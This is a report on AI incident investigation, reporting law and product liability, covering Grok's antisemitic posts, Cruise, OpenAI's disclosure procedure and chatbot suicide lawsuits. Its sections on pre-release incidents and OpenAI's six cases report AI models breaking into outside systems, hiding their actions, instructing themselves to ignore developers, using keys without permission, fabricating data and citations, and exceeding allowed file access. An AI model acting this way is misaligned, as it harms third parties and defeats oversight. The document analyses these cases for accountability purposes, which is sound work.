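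The investigator then replays the saved conversation many times, because the same input may produce a different reply each time. If 1% of replays go wrong, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 replays and a 5% chance in 300, so 100 replays without a failure are weak evidence that anything has changed.

Once the behaviour appears reliably, the investigator changes one component at a time and keeps the rest the same. Suppose a company has changed both its model and its instructions, and counts the bad replies in 1,000 replays of each combination of old and new versions.

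| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 1 |
| New model | 1 | 40 |

Restoring either the old instructions or the old model cuts the bad replies from 40 to one, so the fault lies in the combination of the two changes. An investigator who tests only the instructions will blame them alone. A combination of changes also caused the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

An investigator may also wrongly clear two changes when either is enough to cause the behaviour by itself, because undoing only one of them makes no difference. Adding the changes to the old version one at a time would reveal this. Testing every combination is the most thorough method, but five changes give 32 combinations.

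A model's own explanation of an incident is poor evidence. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that a deleted database could not be recovered. The reasoning a model writes while it works is more useful, but may be becoming less so. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

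A fix needs testing on the conversations that went wrong, on new ones of the same kind, and on ordinary ones in case the fix has damaged something else. Somebody also has to ask why the company's checks let the fault through. The reason usually involves people and procedures, and a company may be less willing to publish it.

### xAI's account of Grok's posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of this was unprompted. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and published an explanation three days later.

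By xAI's account, it updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The code ran "upstream" of Grok, meaning that it handled material before the model received it. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which parts matter, and blamed three instructions:

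- one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- one told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

xAI said that together these made Grok favour engaging replies over its usual values and repeat whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

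This explanation is plausible, since Microsoft had found in 2023 that Bing's chatbot tended to copy a user's tone. It is also unusually specific. For example, it gives a period of 16 hours from 11 p.m., which ended at 3 p.m. the next day, so Grok kept posting for about three hours or more after the engineers had noticed the problem.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The ablations can't establish that. They can show that Grok didn't behave this way without the three instructions, but another model might have received the same instructions and declined to praise Hitler. To rule out the model as a contributing cause, xAI would have had to give the instructions to several models and get similar posts from all of them. Perhaps it meant only that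 it had not changed the model that night, which is a much weaker claim.

A competing explanation comes from *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), which reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. All of these explanations could be partly true.

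Nobody outside xAI could confirm the cause, because they did not have the faulty version, a record of which instructions were active at each hour, or the ablation results with the number of replays. The published system prompt was little help, because the old instructions had reached Grok by another route. Grok posted that the episode was a "bug-induced nightmare", but a chatbot's description of its own fault is not independent evidence.

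### What Cruise left out

An investigation is of limited use to the public if the company doesn't share its findings. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) under the car. Engineers later found that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

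More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. Cruise met regulators that day and played them a video of the collision. Its staff chose to let the video show the dragging rather than mention it, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left the dragging out. Quinn Emanuel found that managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact.

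California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to a California regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

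Those penalties were tiny for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing permission to operate did it far more harm. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the incomplete reports were at most part of the cause.

Cruise had a fairly good case on the first impact, which a human driver had caused. It lost that advantage by failing to report that its own software then made the car drag the pedestrian six metres. A report to a regulator should therefore describe everything the product did from before the event until it was safe, including what happened after the part covered in the news.

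### Who has to report what

Cruise had to report because a 2021 NHTSA order requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Rules for other AI products are newer and differ in almost every respect.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | Authorities | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
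| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it and have the most capable models, to the Commission's AI Office | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Officials; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
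| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Officials; anonymised yearly report from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Officials; some information exempt from disclosure | January 2027 |
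| US crash-reporting order | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles, to NHTSA | Crashes with the automated system in use in the last 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones | The public, with some details withheld | June 2021; five-day deadline since June 2025 |

Article 73 and Article 72 (the Act's rule on monitoring) each have two start dates because no system counts as high-risk yet. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" even if they haven't signed the code.

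The three state laws define an incident in nearly the same words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must report if:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
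- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself, however valuable or dangerous the model is. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* give matching definitions for the other two states, so an event that is not reportable under one law will usually not be reportable under the others.

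New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company still deciding whether an event meets the definition could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet, and New York's wording makes that argument harder to make. Summaries of the Illinois law differ on who must report. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says frontier developers must, while BillTrack50 says only large ones must.

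California requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but it sets a penalty only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

A California report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Cruise could have filled in a form like that without mentioning the dragging. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, whereas the EU code requires updates and a final report. A short form makes sense for the first 72 hours, when nobody knows much, but a regulator needs a fuller account afterwards.

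### Four events tested against the rules

The table below applies these definitions to four events. Some happened before the rules existed, so the table shows what would happen if they occurred with all the rules in effect.

| Event | The three state laws | EU code of practice | Article 73 | US crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Probably not | Yes, if the developer suspects that its model contributed | Usually not | No |
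| Grok's posts of July 2025 | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | No | No | No | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No | Only if the harm to property is serious | Usually not | No |

The suicide falls outside the second part of the state definition because one death is far below 50. The third part covers a single death, but only after a "loss of control", which the California law doesn't define. The developer of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user can still switch it off, so most lawyers would probably say the developer has not lost control. The EU code doesn't require a loss of control, and it covers deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. However, the developer has to suspect a link, and may not hear about the death until the family sues.

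Grok's posts caused no physical injuries. They could come under the EU code only if they breached a duty in EU law meant to protect fundamental rights. Much of the law against hate speech is national and mostly applies to people who speak or publish, so xAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

The robotaxi case is the only one of the four that a regulator would almost certainly hear about within days. The rules for advanced models don't cover it because a driving system isn't a general-purpose model. Article 73 doesn't cover it either, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws.

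California's definition of property includes intangible property, so the deleted database can count as a loss. But the threshold is $1 billion from one incident, and losses from separate incidents aren't added together, even if the same model causes them all. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that several developers complained in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. No American law for advanced models would have required a report of these incidents as described.

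The rules for advanced models would not cover Grok's posts or most database deletions, and only the EU code would be likely to cover the suicide. These gaps are partly deliberate, because the state laws are meant for catastrophes. A rule that covered every harmful reply would also produce too many reports for their readers to handle.

Drug regulation has a useful way to limit the number of urgent reports. American drug makers must report a side effect to the FDA within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, meaning the drug's official label doesn't already list it. Other side effects go into periodic reports. An AI rule could treat a model's published documentation as its label and require quick reports of serious behaviour that the documentation doesn't describe. That would suit this kind of failure better than a count of deaths. But developers would be tempted to list every conceivable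 fault in advance, as drug makers sometimes do, so the regulator would have to object to vague warnings.

### Incidents before release

In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners had found its models going beyond the intended limits of their tests. These events happened without a public release, but they harmed third parties as a released product might.

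Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't require anyone to report the break-ins. He is probably right, because the break-ins caused no known injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage, and so don't meet the definition of an incident. The fact that the models were unreleased wouldn't exempt them, since California's law covers models in internal use and its form includes a question about internal use.

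The deception category is the only one that might apply. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions at Hugging Face. But the developer has to judge whether it was the target of the deception, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and whether the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that preferred not to report could use any of these judgements to justify not doing so.

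The EU code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model not yet on the market. If the intruder reached personal data, the breached organisation may have its own duty to report under ordinary data-protection law, even though it knows the least about the model.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would fill part of the gap, but the wording Engadget quotes doesn't mention reporting the findings to anyone.

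### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers didn't intend. The announcement followed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said in its defence that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of shared software.

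Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the procedure works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed limit |

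If colleagues decide against disclosing an incident, an OpenAI employee can appeal to senior leadership. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, published reports describe what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the incident, and OpenAI may publish them before it has fully solved the problem.

The most serious cases get the loosest deadline. The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track. A slow track makes sense because publishing details of a security hole before the victim has closed it would help other attackers. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice in such cases, but a firm deadline for that notice would make the procedure much stronger.

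OpenAI published its first six cases with the announcement:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions in the summaries it uses to continue long tasks, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as real.
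- A model correctly answered a question about large lakes but needed a web page to cite. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public file-sharing site, although their instructions allowed only local files.

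No law in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents. The Astra case comes closest, because the model was directing itself to disregard its developer.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 9 August for the Astra case, 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 25 May for the access key and the lakes. OpenAI therefore published these cases between 38 and 114 days after discovery. Its new deadlines would be a great improvement for the simpler cases.

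Discovery took longer. Fried and Sabin report that the uploads made to obtain citations and search results happened in October and January. If the lake case was one of these, OpenAI took roughly four to seven months to notice it. A deadline that starts when the company discovers a problem does not shorten that delay.

OpenAI warns that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. They also don't show how complete its disclosures are, because its own staff decide what to publish. Many security experts said basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. The two explanations call for different fixes, so an outside investigator would want to know how much each contributed.

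### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect cases from many companies, but most can't be used to find out how common a failure is. For example, software compiled the OECD's entry on GPT-5.6 from news stories. Another company can still read the entry and decide to test its own agent for the same fault, and a court or investigator can use it as dated evidence that the danger was public knowledge by July 2026.

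The entry doesn't include the number of people who used GPT-5.6 without losing anything. The number of incidents in a database is roughly how much people use AI products, multiplied by how often a use leads to harm and by the share of that harm that people report. Suppose these three factors change over a year as follows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 500 million |
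| Harmful conversations per million | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful conversations in total | 100 | 250 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 50 |

Each conversation is now half as risky, but the number of people harmed has risen by 150%. The fivefold rise in reports therefore doesn't mean that the product has become five times as dangerous, but the increase in harm is still a concern. Someone choosing a product cares mostly about the rate per conversation, while someone planning hospital or police services needs the total number of people harmed.

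The same problem affects real figures. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in about the same period, so the rise in incidents doesn't prove that AI products were getting worse. Dividing incidents by ChatGPT users would mean little, however, because the database covers many other products.

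Much of what enters these databases depends on news coverage. Journalists write about strange conversations and famous companies more readily than about a patient whose sepsis alert never came. A report of one harm also makes similar harms newsworthy for a while, so a cluster of entries may reflect news interest as much as how often the harm occurs. The incidents also differ enormously in scale. The millions of sexualised images that Grok produced around New Year could count as one incident, and so could a single wrong answer from a shop's chatbot.

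Classifying causes is harder still. The OECD's reporting form includes a question about the cause, but journalists usually can't find it out. If xAI's statement were the only source, whoever classified Grok's posts would record the cause as a fault in the instructions rather than in the model, and outsiders couldn't check that claim.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. If one database has 200 incidents for a given year, another has 150, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. The two lists contain 290 different incidents between them, so they would have missed about 210. This assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Databases compiled from the same newspapers break that assumption. They overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low,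 though it could still serve as a minimum.

Better incident counts require mandatory reporting and a measure of how much people use the product. The American crash-reporting order comes closest, because companies must report crashes whether or not a journalist notices, and some publish how many miles their cars have driven. It is still difficult to compare robotaxis with human drivers, because people don't report many minor collisions to the police. Only the companies know how many conversations people have with their chatbots, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate.

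### Confidential or public reports

People are more willing to admit a mistake if nobody will punish them, which is the main argument for confidential reporting. The best-known example is from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

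Pilots, controllers and others have reported near misses and errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and now send in about 100,000 reports a year. NASA runs the system because many pilots wouldn't trust the regulator that could take away their licences. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

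Under this system, NASA publishes many of the reports with identifying details removed, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a near miss at another. Accidents, by contrast, are investigated independently by the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes a detailed account that names the airline and the aircraft. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so that finding the cause stays separate from deciding who pays.

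California has almost reversed this arrangement. Its law covers only the most serious incidents, the equivalent of air crashes, and exempts the reports from the state's public records act. The state will publish only an anonymised summary. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law gives other developers no right to see them, even if their systems have the same fault. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That justifies a delay, and perhaps permanent secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but not permanently withholding a general account of a fatal failure.

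A confidential system for AI near misses would also face problems that aviation doesn't have. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. A pilot reports her own mistake, whereas an AI company reports its product's behaviour and has customers, investors and opposing lawyers to think about. An employee who notices something wrong is a closer equivalent of the pilot. California's special whistleblower protection for AI workers covers only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who spotted the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

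A company that publicly reports its near misses, as OpenAI has begun to do, can look more dangerous than a competitor that says nothing. This makes voluntary reporting hard to sustain, and requiring every developer to report publicly would remove the disadvantage. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the policy report that preceded California's law suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines. The legislature chose confidential reports instead.

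It would make sense to handle AI incidents more as aviation does. A body with no power to punish would take confidential reports of near misses and publish them without names, while deaths and serious harm would lead to public investigations. For AI, the public investigations matter more at present, because no independent body investigates serious failures of chatbots or agents the way transportation safety boards investigate crashes.

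Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state's annual summaries begin in January 2027. If the first one lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, events fell outside the definition, or a developer decided not to report.

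## Who pays for the harm

An injured person usually has to claim money from a company and, if it refuses, sue, because reporting an incident doesn't compensate anyone. What they must prove depends on whether the claim is for negligence (carelessness) or under strict liability.

### Negligence and foreseeability

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law compensates.

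Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of carelessness in an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, it is careless to omit a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a filter for dangerous medical advice costs $2 million a year and would prevent ten injuries a year, each costing $500,000. The filter would prevent $5 million in losses, so omitting it would be careless. If the company could reasonably have expected only two such injuries a year, the filter would prevent only $1 million in losses, and omitting it would not be careless.

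Unforeseen behaviour makes this test hard to apply, because *P* is the probability a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand. If the company never thought of the behaviour, the court has to decide whether it should have.

Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In the British case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, so it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

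By the same reasoning, a chatbot's maker can't escape liability merely because nobody predicted the exact sentence that caused the harm. But liability depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. "Bad medical advice" was foreseeable for any chatbot, but "gradually reinforcing a delusion over three months" may not have been in 2022.

### Two tests of a defective design

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A defect is easiest to prove when one item differs from the rest, such as a cracked bottle. Users of a chatbot mostly get the same model, so their complaint is usually about its design.

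American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and California's Supreme Court adopted both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given how serious and likely the harm is and how much a safer design would cost. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Many other states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design.

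The first test works well for a car whose brakes fail, because everyone knows what brakes should do. People have no such settled expectations of a chatbot. Some treat it as a toy and others as a doctor, and the screen usually shows a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

The second test is difficult because a model has no single faulty part to compare with a better one. A design that would have avoided one harmful reply might have produced others, so a fair comparison needs each design's rate of harm over many conversations. But sometimes an alternative is easy to find. When OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update in April 2025, the previous version was a working alternative that flattered users less. Lawyers could also replay a harmful conversation on several versions.

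The risk-benefit test can also reintroduce foreseeability. Many states count only the risks that the maker could have foreseen, which makes the test resemble negligence. Under *Barker*, a jury can judge the design with hindsight, which is better for people injured by behaviour that nobody predicted.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Before applying either test, an American court has to decide whether the chatbot is a product. Courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, but a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments. A chatbot resembles both, because it conveys ideas and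 people also use it as a tool.

The question of who pays arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective and had caused his death.

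In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. The companies had also argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, which Conway was not prepared to accept at that early stage.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. No one will decide those questions in this case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

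### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and breach of California's unfair competition law.

The parents allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that a safer design was available. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege in their complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but decided not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. If true, this would help the parents under the risk-benefit test, because it suggests that the technology already existed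 and that OpenAI could afford it.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused the product by getting round its safeguards and breaking its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts before using it. Like the parents' complaint, the answer gives one side's account. The misuse defence depends partly on foreseeability, because a maker may still be liable for misuse that it should have expected, and it is predictable that teenagers will ignore terms of use.

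At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with similar cases. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a local news site. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the families were still in court that day and did not yet know whether OpenAI would be found liable.

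A related federal case shows how slowly such disputes move. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Their estates are suing separately. In April 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the state case should end the federal one (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026). The ruling came four months after the federal case began and addressed only procedure.

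In a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families claim that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that the company could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

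The company's argument that it could not foresee the harm is stronger in the shooting case than in *Raine*. A company can expect some suicidal teenagers among hundreds of millions of users, but it would have more trouble foreseeing that a particular user will shoot strangers. Whether the shooting was foreseeable may depend on what the user typed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Some claims are much simpler. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

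A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided Moffatt's case against Air Canada in February 2024 as negligent misrepresentation, an ordinary form of negligence. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812, made up of C$651 in damages plus interest and fees.

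Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the argument seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal person. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. The case was easy, though, because the airline was describing its own fares to a customer and the correct answer was on its website.

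### The new European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, keeping strict liability and adapting it to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some summaries still give 9 December because lawmakers corrected the date in May.

Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules, but the new directive expressly includes it. A company that puts its own brand on a chatbot counts as its manufacturer, even if another company developed the underlying model. If the model is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial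 product is liable for its defects.

The final draft of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. The recitals, which explain the articles and guide courts in applying them, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a general notice that a chatbot may be wrong offers it less protection.

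The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. For an AI product, this could include test results, conversation logs and earlier incident reports. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

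- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If a product is shown to be defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them if the claimant shows they are likely. According to the recitals, a claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's workings make proof difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

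The presumption about safety rules will have limited effect at first. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027, so companies have fewer mandatory rules to violate.

Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. This change is important for AI products because a harmful update like GPT-4o's can arrive long after the first sale.

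A claimant has three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
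- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim under the directive, so it would not help someone wrongly rejected by hiring software. Jason Lemkin couldn't have used it to claim compensation for the database that Replit's agent deleted, because he was using the data for work.

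It may be unclear which rules apply to a chatbot that was already on sale before the start date. A substantial modification turns an existing product into a new one, so Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. But unless safety law defines what is substantial, a change counts only if the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a danger. A company that replaces the model in its chatbot could argue that it had always planned to do so and that the old rules still apply.

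### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The new directive keeps a controversial exception, the development risk defence. A company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence separates unforeseeable behaviour from unforeseen behaviour more strictly than everyday usage does, because the recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible. A company can't use the defence just because its own staff didn't know about the defect.

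If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a test of about 3 million conversations would probably reveal it. On a strict reading, the defect is therefore discoverable and the defence fails, even if few companies would pay for such a large test. A company would have a better argument if its model behaved well whenever it detected a test and no known method could have revealed this behaviour.

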